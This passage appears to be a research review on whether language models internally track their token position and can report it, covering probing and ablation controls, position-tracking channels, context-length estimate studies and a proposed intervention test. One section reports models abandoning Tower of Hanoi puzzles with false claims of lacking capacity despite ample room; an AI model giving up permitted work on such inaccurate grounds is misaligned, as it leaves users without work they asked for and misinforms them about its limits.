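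*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) describes the full four-step test of whether a model uses a piece of information. The model must contain the information, do worse when researchers remove it, do worse than when they remove the same amount of random information, and recover when they put the original information back.

Even carefully removing the information a probe reads can fail to show that the model uses it. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained small two-layer transformers to close nested brackets correctly. Probes could read how deeply nested each bracket was and how far apart brackets were in the nesting structure. Removing the directions for depth or distance had almost no effect, although removing the same number of random directions instead of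 the distance directions caused substantial drops. But preventing a closing bracket from attending to its matching bracket lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for blocking a random connection.

When Sharma and colleagues intervened on the queries and keys instead, they found that the same directions help determine where attention goes. The effect of removing these directions therefore depends on where in the network researchers remove them, so the earlier result isn't enough to conclude that these models don't use depth and distance.

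### Finding channels that track position

Yu and colleagues wanted to reduce language models' tendency to overlook information in the middle of a long prompt. They suspected that position information in the hidden states contributes to this tendency, so they searched for single coordinates, or channels, whose values rise or fall steadily with position.

The search starts from the averages over 2,000 random strings of length 1,000 and fits a cubic curve to each channel at every layer. A channel qualifies if its curve only rises or only falls in more than a quarter of the layers. The search keeps the ten smoothest channels, as measured by

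∫ |h″(p)|² dp

where h(p) is the channel's average value at position p. A straight line scores 0, and a curve that bends sharply scores high. Finally, Yu and colleagues scaled each of the ten channels in turn and kept the one that gave the lowest loss on 100 examples of a retrieval task.

This was channel 213 in Mistral-7B and channel 2,393 in both LLaMA-2-7B and Vicuna-7B, a further-trained version of LLaMA-2.

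To see where the trend comes from, Yu and colleagues prevented the 400th to 600th tokens from attending to the first 400. The values of channel 213 for these tokens dropped significantly. When they instead subtracted 200 from the tokens' RoPE position indices, the values changed only slightly. The trend therefore seems to come mainly from the causal mask, in line with the other evidence on RoPE decoders.

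### Moving attention by changing position

In the retrieval task, the model gets a list of 50 key-value pairs of random strings and has to give the value for one of the keys. In Mistral-7B, layers 15 to 20 attend to the requested pair, but less strongly when it is in the middle of the list.

Yu and colleagues first changed the causal mask in layers 2 to 8 (1 to 8, according to their appendix) so that the tokens of the requested pair could attend only to each other and to the very first token, much as if the pair came first in the list. Attention to the pair in layers 15 to 20 increased wherever the pair was in the list, and so did accuracy. For pairs in the middle, attention rose almost to the level for the first pair. Since the later layers kept their normal mask and RoPE indices, the effect must have reached them through the hidden states.

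However, besides position information, the change removes the information that the tokens of the 25th pair normally take in from the 24 pairs before it. Without that information, their hidden states may be easier to match with the question, whatever they contain about position. To separate the two explanations, one could let the pair attend to as many tokens as usual but replace the other pairs with neutral filler.

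In a more specific experiment, Yu and colleagues subtracted 0.3 from channel 213 in layers 15 to 20 for the tokens of the 26th pair, the requested one. Attention to that pair rose above attention to the first pair. The same happened when they changed the 36th pair instead, even though the question wasn't about it. So lowering this channel draws attention to a pair whether or not it is relevant.

They don't report the effect of subtracting 0.3 from a randomly chosen channel. Without this control, the experiment shows that channel 213 affects attention, but not whether other channels would have the same effect. Attention also rose above the first pair's level, which may mean that the change pushed the channel outside its normal range.

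### Scaling one channel

To improve retrieval, Yu and colleagues then multiplied the selected channel by a factor in the middle layers when computing the last token's query and the keys it is compared with. A factor of 0 removes the channel, and −1 reverses its sign. The table gives the accuracy on lists of 140 pairs, about 10,000 tokens long, averaged over five places for the requested pair in the list.

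| Model | Factor | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | −1 | 55.6% | 63.8% |
| LLaMA-2-13B | −1 | 71.0% | 53.9% |
| Vicuna-7B | 0 | 20.0% | 31.1% |
| Vicuna-13B | 0 | 62.2% | 73.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 0 | 94.2% | 94.2% |
| Gemma-7B | 0 | 82.3% | 97.5% |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 0.2 | 79.6% | 92.5% |
| MPT-30B | 0 | 50.7% | 65.9% |

The largest gain was 15.2 percentage points, in both Gemma and MPT. LLaMA-2-13B lost 17.1 points, and Mistral, the model used in the mask and channel experiments, did not change on average. Yu and colleagues had chosen the channels and factors using the same kind of task, so the gains may be smaller on other kinds. But the method also improved answers to questions about a set of 20 documents by up to 9.3 points, and scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed in the three models they checked.

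In Vicuna-7B, scaling the channel by a factor above 1 shifted attention towards the beginning of the list, and scaling it by a negative factor shifted attention towards the end. This links the channel more closely to position, because a channel unrelated to position could affect attention but would be unlikely to do so in this orderly way.

But a channel can track position smoothly without being useful. When Yu and colleagues skipped the last step of the search and chose a channel only for its steady, smooth trend, LLaMA-2-7B scored 30.1% on the document questions, compared with 40.6% with the full search and 31.3% without scaling. Gemma also scored slightly lower than it did without scaling. Some channels may therefore track position well but have little influence on where the model attends when it answers.

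### A direction that hardly matters

Ruscio and colleagues' result in Llama-3.2-1B seems to point the other way. Removing the direction that best predicts position lowered their measure, ΔR², by only 3%, while switching off 52 random heads lowered it by 17%.

The appropriate control for the first figure would have been to remove a random direction, but Ruscio and colleagues don't report doing this. The second figure comes from switching off 52 random heads, about a tenth of the model's heads, which is a much larger change than removing one direction. They chose 52 to match a different experiment, in which switching off the 52 heads that attend most to the first token lowered the measure by 8%. So the 3% shows that the effect doesn't depend much on this one direction, but it doesn't show whether the direction matters more than others.

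It also doesn't show that the model can do without position, because removing one direction need not remove the information. Suppose that two coordinates of a hidden state contain

(p + c, c)

where p is the position and c is something about the content. The best linear probe subtracts the second coordinate from the first and reads p perfectly. If researchers remove this direction, both coordinates become

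p/2 + c

The original probe can no longer recover position, since the difference is always zero. But an attention head that reads the first coordinate still receives half of the position signal. If c varies half as much as p, a newly trained linear probe would reach an R² of 0.5.

Real models show the same problem. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) removed ten directions that distinguish the language of a text. On three models, the original probe's accuracy fell to 24–36%, but a retrained probe was right more than 99.7% of the time. There are exceptions. In *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026), the information that determines whether a word takes "a" or "an" lay in a single direction of the word embeddings. Position is less likely to lie in a single direction, because GPT-2's position vectors follow a helix and some of its heads write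 a second version of the position code in other directions.

*Refit the Probe* (2026) therefore argues that removing one probe direction can't show whether a model needs the information, whatever the result. It recommends training a new probe after each removal to check that the information is gone. When it removed whole subspaces until no linear probe could read the property, the models did depend on what it had removed. Ruscio and colleagues don't report retraining a probe.

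A network can also compensate for a removal. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when researchers disable one attention layer, another layer often makes up for part of the loss. According to *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), Rushing and Nanda earlier traced some of this to layer normalization, which can amplify what remains when part of a vector is missing. The causal mask can also supply position information again after it is removed, because the mask still acts in every later layer.

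Both results can hold if a model stores position redundantly. Removing one copy changes little because others remain, but pushing one copy far from its usual value can still change attention a great deal.

The two studies also measured different things. Ruscio and colleagues averaged over many heads and pairs of tokens in Wikipedia passages of 256 tokens, and didn't connect their measure to anything the model does. Yu and colleagues measured how strongly the last token attended to one item in a list, in layers that specialise in finding that item. A channel could strongly affect that attention and still contribute very little to an average over all heads. Applying both methods to the same model, with random channels and directions as controls, would show which explanation is right.

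### Steering attention without an estimate

An attention head can respond to position even if nothing in the model represents "this is token 800". If a head's queries and keys give channel 213 a negative weight, tokens with lower values in that channel get higher attention scores. The head doesn't have to convert the value into a number of tokens or compare it with anything. This would be enough to explain the channel experiment.

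*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) describes a similar case. Removing all of GPT-2's position vectors greatly weakened the attention sink at the first token, and swapping the first token's position signal with another token's changed where the sink appeared. The model clearly uses position here, but only to distinguish the first token from the rest.

The evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses its character count is stronger. Gurnee and colleagues replaced the internal count for one line with other counts, and the model's line-break predictions changed accordingly. An equivalent experiment for absolute position would give the 800th token the position signal of the 200th and check whether the model then behaves as it normally does at the 200th. In the closest experiment, Dong and colleagues stretched the positional vectors of a model without position encodings, which restored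 its predictions on texts longer than any in training. This shows that the model needs familiar positional vectors to work properly, but not that it extracts an index from them.

The channel experiment also changed the tokens that the model was attending to, not the token it was processing, so it is evidence about how a model treats earlier items depending on their position. None of these interventions tested whether a model uses its own current position, which it would need to say how far into a text it is.

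## Could a model's statement about its position draw on this state?

A model that outputs "we are about 10,000 tokens in" could in principle be using the position information in its hidden states, but there is no direct evidence that any current model does this. When researchers ask models how long their context is, the answers are often far off, and a model could answer just as accurately by estimating the length of the visible text. To find out where the answers come from, researchers would have to change the internal position signal while keeping the text the same, then ask again.

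### What a grounded report needs

A model's statement about its position is grounded if its internal position signal produces the statement. The signal therefore has to be present at the token where the model answers. This condition is easier to meet for the current position than for most facts about a text. The answering token is the last one in the context, so its own position is the number of tokens so far, and the model doesn't have to retrieve that number from another token. To say at which token a user first mentioned Paris, the model would have to attend to that token and retrieve its position.

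The signal also has to be able to affect the output. The last layer's hidden state determines the next token, and probes have generally recovered position less accurately from that layer than from the middle layers. A middle layer could still convert the signal into a number word and pass that on instead. But a large number usually takes several tokens. If a tokenizer splits 12400 into "124" and "00", the first token is the same as for 1240 and 124000, so the model still needs the signal, or something derived from it, to determine how many digits to add.

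The model must also have learned which values of the signal correspond to which numbers. This is hard to learn from ordinary text, which rarely includes token positions. Writers who state a length give it in words or pages and count only their own document. In training, that document may come after several others in the same sequence, so the stated length may be far from the token position. Token counts do appear in the logs of AI software, but a count made with one model's tokenizer is wrong for another's.

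Finally, the statement has to change when the signal changes, because a model could have the signal, the route and the right numbers and still base its answer on the text instead of the signal.

### Remaining context

Users often care less about a model's position than about how much room it has left, which is a derived quantity:

remaining context = window size − position

The hidden states can supply at most the position. The window size has to come from training or from the prompt, and training is unreliable because developers run the same model with different limits. In *LLM Agents Are Latent Context Managers*, Xu, Li and Zhang (2026) gave DeepSeek-V4-Pro 128,000 tokens in one experiment and an active window of 12,000 in another. A model that relied on a window size learned in training could be wrong in both cases.

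Subtraction also magnifies errors near the end of the window. Suppose a model with a 200,000-token window always underestimates its position by 40%. At the 50,000th token, it would estimate that it had 170,000 tokens left instead of 150,000, which is harmless. At the 180,000th, it would estimate 92,000 instead of 20,000.

Developers can avoid the problem by putting token counts in the prompt. *BAGEN* (2026) tests whether AI agents understand their budgets. Its prompt lists the tokens used in each completed turn and the total allowed, and the model has to say whether it can finish the task and how many more tokens it needs. The model can get the remaining budget by arithmetic, so the difficult part is predicting how many tokens the remaining work will take. That prediction is closer to the forecast of remaining output that Merzouk and colleagues decoded than to an estimate of position.

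Position can also differ from the number of tokens a model has used. *Context Language Models* notes that some chat systems, including the default setup for Qwen3.6-27B, delete the model's reasoning from earlier turns. If the model wrote 5,000 tokens of reasoning in its last turn, its context is now 5,000 tokens shorter than the running total. An internal position signal would match the shortened context, because the deleted tokens aren't used to compute the new hidden states.

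### How models answer when asked

*Context Language Models* gave three models the same 50 prompts and compared their estimates of prompt length with the lengths the providers reported. GPT-5.4 came closest, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 tended to guess too low. On longer prompts, the models repeatedly gave certain estimates, such as 6,200, 9,800 and 10,400 tokens. For an 8,000-token prompt, both 6,200 and 9,800 would be off by 1,800 tokens, or more than a fifth.

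The researchers suspect that the models learned these values from token counts in their training data. This may explain the choice of numbers, but it doesn't rule out an internal signal. A model that represents a quantity only roughly may output a familiar number nearby, much as people round to the nearest ten. A signal that rises smoothly with position could therefore produce clustered answers.

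The estimates improved when the prompt contained a token count a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through, and later counts helped more. Simple arithmetic could produce the same pattern without an internal counter. If a model misjudges the length of any stretch of text by 40%, a correct count at the halfway point leaves only half of the text to misjudge, so the error in the total falls to 20%. A count at three quarters reduces it to 10%.

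Xu and colleagues tested four models on much longer texts. They used transcripts from LOCA-Bench, a benchmark in which AI agents carry out long tasks such as sorting emails and filling in spreadsheets. They cut each transcript just before the agent first moved material out of its context, removed everything that revealed token counts, and capped the length at 100,000 tokens. The models then estimated the size of the whole transcript and of single messages, and compared pairs of messages whose sizes differed by less than a factor of two. Random guessing would get half of these comparisons right.

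| Model | Median error, whole transcript | Median error, single message | Correct choice of larger message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 37% | 67% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 44% | 28% | 75% |
| GLM-5 | 48% | 35% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43% | 24% | 68% |

A model that underestimated by 84% would call a 50,000-token transcript 8,000 tokens long, and one that always answered "one token" would do only slightly worse, with an error of nearly 100%. Adding a list of message sizes to the prompt reduced the median error for the whole transcript to zero for all four models.

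Xu and colleagues also report that the estimates had almost no correlation with the true sizes. This is weaker evidence than the errors, because the transcripts may have been similar in length. Agents have the most reason to move material out of their context when it is nearly full, and the cap limited transcripts to 100,000 tokens. If most transcripts were near that limit, their sizes may have varied too little to show much correlation with the estimates.

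The difference between the first two columns is more informative. The size of the whole transcript is almost the same as the position of the answering token, so a model that could read its own position should find it easier to estimate than the size of a single message, which would require retrieving two earlier positions and subtracting one from the other. Yet all four models were more accurate on single messages. This would make sense if the models judged size from the text, since a model has probably seen many messages of a familiar length but few transcripts of 100,000 tokens. A position signal that gets coarser with length wouldn't explain the result, because the difference between two coarse positions is an even less reliable guide to the size of a message.

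Part of the error may come from the scoring. Xu and colleagues counted tokens with the tokenizer of their test software, but each model splits text in its own way. A model could count its own tokens perfectly and still appear wrong. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026) found that the same context limit holds different amounts of text in different models and for different types of text. But a different tokenizer is unlikely to explain an error of 84%, or the better results on single messages.

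### Claims about running out of room

Models sometimes say, unprompted, that a task exceeds their limits. Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context*, studied such claims in six models attempting the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs. All the puzzles were well within the models' token limits. Yet Claude Sonnet 3.7 gave up and said that it lacked the capacity in 73% of its failures. The newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 11% of its failures.

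These claims are unlikely to be reports of position. A model that gives up before writing out a solution may be only a few hundred tokens into its context, where a position signal would indicate plenty of room. The model is more likely reacting to the expected length of the solution.

After each attempt, the researchers asked the model how many tokens it had needed. The estimates averaged about 24% too high when the model had expressed worries about its limits and 19% too low when it hadn't. High and low guesses partly cancel in such averages, which may partly explain why these estimates look more accurate than those on transcripts. The prompt also contained the solution, so the model could judge the solution's length from the text. A puzzle with n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so at about ten tokens per move, a model could calculate that a ten-disk solution takes roughly 10,000 tokens without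 counting them.

Igbinedion and colleagues argue that overestimating the tokens required leads models to give up. But the estimates came after the attempts, so a model that had just declared a task too long may have given a high number simply because that was consistent with its earlier statement.

### Counting words

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TASE*, tested over 30 models on ten tasks involving small units of text in English, Chinese and Korean. In one task, models count the tokens in a sentence or write a sentence with a given number of tokens. "Token" here means an ordinary unit of writing, such as a word, not a unit of the model's tokenizer. OpenAI's o3 was the highest-scoring model overall, with 65.6%, compared with 89.2% for human testers. The leading models came close to human accuracy on simple counting, but models often failed to write text of a required length. Newer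 models may well do better.

Scores like these are weak evidence of whether a model represents its token position. A model with a perfect token index could still miscount words, since one word can be several tokens. If a model numbers the words one by one in its written reasoning, it could also get the right answer without any index.

### Judging length from the text

A model can estimate its position from what it has read, without any internal counter. If a conversation has about 30 messages of roughly 300 tokens each, 9,000 tokens is a reasonable estimate. Xu and colleagues make a similar assumption in their theoretical analysis, that an agent without printed counts gets only a noisy indication of size from the content. Their experiment doesn't test this assumption, because it measures how good the estimates are, not where they come from.

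Texts of the same length can contain very different numbers of tokens. *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* (2026) found between 2.4 and 5.5 bytes per token, depending on the document, where a byte is about one English letter. A passage of 4,096 bytes was about 1,000 tokens in one book and 1,600 in another. A model that knew the exact number of bytes and assumed four per token would estimate 40% too few tokens at 2.4 bytes per token and 38% too many at 5.5. Three of the models in the transcript test made errors close to these, although that doesn't show that they used this method.

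One could compare a model's estimates of its token position in texts with the same number of letters but very different numbers of tokens, such as plain prose and lists of rare chemical names. If the estimates were the same for both, the model would be judging the amount of text rather than counting tokens. If they were higher for the chemical names, the model might be using an internal count, or it might have learned that rare names take many tokens.

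In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), Siyuan Song, Harvey Lederman and colleagues propose a general standard for such cases, under which a model introspects only if it gets information about its internal states more reliably than a third party could with the same amount of computation or less. In their experiments, models reasoning about their own temperature (the setting that controls how random their output is) could appear to introspect without meeting this standard.

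Applied strictly, the standard rules out introspection about token position altogether. Anyone with the model's tokenizer can count the tokens exactly with almost no effort, so a model can't be more reliable than that outsider. A fairer comparison would give the outsider only the text. For example, a second model with a different tokenizer could estimate how many tokens the first model's context contains. If the second model did just as well, there would be no reason to think the first was reading an internal signal. If the first did much better, its advantage could still come from familiarity with its own tokenizer.

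### Information that doesn't reach the answer

A model may answer poorly even when its hidden states contain the relevant information. In *Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures*, Lu, Gao and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct lists of 100 pairs of random identifiers and asked for the partner of one of them. They trained linear probes on the last token of the prompt to predict which pair the question was about. At some layer, a probe could do this almost perfectly, even for prompts the model answered wrongly or not at all. The researchers describe this as the model knowing but not telling. Probes also did better than the model when the answer was in one of 30 documents.

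The experiment does not fully support that description. The probe had to identify a place in the list, whereas the model had to copy out the identifier stored there and did not have to report the place. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that locating a document and citing from it are distinct abilities. An item's place in a list is also different from the model's own position. But the document task shows how information can fade before the output. When the relevant document was in the middle, probe accuracy peaked and then declined in later layers.

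*Causal Tongue-Tie* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) compares a linear probe's answers with the models' own answers to the same questions. Each prompt describes an invented world that contradicts common sense, such as one where smoking prevents lung cancer, and contains a yes-or-no question about cause and effect. On 80 such questions, the probe gave the answer supported by the prompt at least 96.9% of the time in each of eight models. The models' own answers were right only 35–52.5% of the time.

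Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy depended heavily on the form of the question. It was right 26.3% of the time when answering yes or no, but 98.8% when choosing between two options, labelled A and B, that gave opposite directions of cause and effect. The information could therefore reach the output, but not as a plain yes or no. Ding and Zhang warn that their original probe labels were partly confounded with the format of the question, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

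Similarly, a model that can't produce the right number for its position might still choose correctly between "under 5,000 tokens" and "over 50,000 tokens". The tests of context length required a number, so they may have missed coarse information about position that models could express in another form.

### Internal states that do reach the answer

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), by Jack Lindsey of the AI company Anthropic, shows that some internal states can affect what a model says about itself. Lindsey used a method called concept injection. He recorded the activations that a word such as "bread" produces and subtracted the average for other words to get a vector for the concept. He then added this vector to the hidden states of a Claude model during an unrelated conversation and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. With the best settings,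 Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time.

Lindsey's injected concepts were words rather than positions or counts. Words are a favourable case because a vector for "bread" already makes the word "bread" more likely in the output. No similar link is known between the hidden-state pattern that marks the 8,000th token and words for that position. The experiment therefore shows that a model can sometimes report a change in its activations, but it gives little reason to expect that a model can report its position.

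Dai and Fan's work on strings of identical items is closer, because it concerns numbers. Shifting the internal count changed the answer in some of their models, so a model can use an internal count to state a number, though reliably only for short strings. But these models were asked to count a visible set of items, which is much more common in ordinary text than stating a token index.

### Could training make position reportable?

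Training could teach a model to express its position as a number, and the examples would be easy to make. One can cut any text at a random point and use the token count as the correct answer. Zuo and colleagues' small models already learned to state an index in short strings of digits. For a large model, random starting points and varied content would make it harder to get the answer right by inferring position from what the text says.

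Even training for another purpose may help. Xu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to teach Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, to decide when to move material out of its context. Its judgement of its own context when the prompt contained no token counts improved along with its results. The training didn't reward accurate estimates as such, but it makes sense that they would improve when poor context management lowers the model's reward. The model could have learned to judge the text more accurately, to use an internal position signal, or both.

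There is also behavioural evidence that models without this training lack a usable sense of how full their context is. Xu and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash tools for moving material out of its context and reading it back later. With a display showing token counts, the age of each message and whether it was still in the context, the model solved 38 of 75 tasks, moving material out 69 times and reading it back 105 times. Without the display, it solved 28, moving material out 255 times and reading it back 57 times. A model that could sense its own position should have depended less on the display. However, the lack of token counts may account for only part of the difference, because the model also lost the other information.

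If the software always displays the current token count during training, this could keep a model from learning to use an internal signal, because copying the count is easier and more accurate than working it out from the hidden states. The model could then give perfect answers with the display but poor ones without it.

The argument for a usable state relies mostly on what training could achieve. The behavior of current models is evidence against it, especially for exact counts. Their poor numerical estimates don't rule out a coarse sense of being early or late in a long context, which would need far less precision.

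### Changing the signal and asking again

The decisive experiment would keep the text fixed, change the model's internal position signal, and check whether the position the model states changes as predicted. This requires a model with public weights. The first step would be to compute the positional vector v(t) for each position t, as Dong and colleagues did, using texts that start at random points in documents.

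Next, one would give the model a text of p tokens that ends with the question "How many tokens are in this context?" At the tokens of the question, one would replace the signal for the true position with the signal for another position, q:

new hidden state = old hidden state − v(p) + v(q)

The change should cover all the question's tokens and several layers. If it affected only one token at one layer, later layers could restore the true signal through the causal mask or by attending to unchanged tokens. Adding a constant to the RoPE position indices instead would not work, because it leaves the hidden states unchanged apart from rounding.

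The prediction has to allow for the model's usual errors. Let g(t) be its average answer for ordinary texts of t tokens. The result is then

response = (answer after the change − answer before) / (g(q) − g(p))

A response of 1 means the answer moves as far as it would if the text really had q tokens, and 0 means it doesn't move. Suppose a model typically answers 6,200 for texts of 10,000 tokens and 9,800 for texts of 20,000. With a response of 1, changing the signal from the 10,000th position to the 20,000th would raise its answer by 3,600, not by 10,000. Because models tend to repeat certain values, a small effect might not change the most likely answer. Averaging over many texts or comparing the probabilities the model gives to different numbers would be better.

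Several controls are necessary. Adding a random vector of the same size should have little effect. If it also changes the answer, the original vector might be changing the answer only by disrupting the model. The original vector should not affect answers to other numerical questions, such as how many people a story mentions. If those numbers rose too, the vector would be making the model favour large numbers in general. Finally, one could print a correct token count just before the question. If the model copies that count, altering the signal should not change its answer, which would show that the model can switch between the two sources.

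No published experiment appears to have tested a model's stated token position in this way. Dai and Fan came closest, but their models were counting visible items. The researchers who changed line breaks, attention or answer length didn't ask the models to state a count or a position.

A response near 1, with clean controls, would be strong evidence that the model's statement draws on its position signal. A response near 0 would be harder to interpret. In Ding and Zhang's experiments, changing the hidden state along the probe's direction shifted accuracy on yes-or-no questions by at most 2.5 percentage points. But when they replaced the whole hidden state in a late layer with one from a matched question that agreed with common sense, Qwen2.5-7B corrected 57% of its wrong answers. Random answers would have corrected about half, so the effect is smaller than it seems, although replacing the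 state with a random one did clearly worse.

If changing the averaged signal had no effect on the stated position, the next step would be to replace the full hidden states. One could put the same final passage and question after a short text and after a long one, then copy the question's hidden states from the long version into the short one. These states would also contain information about the longer text, so a change in the answer would be weaker evidence for a position signal. If the answer still did not change, the model would have to be getting its estimate from the earlier tokens, which it can still attend to after the replacement.
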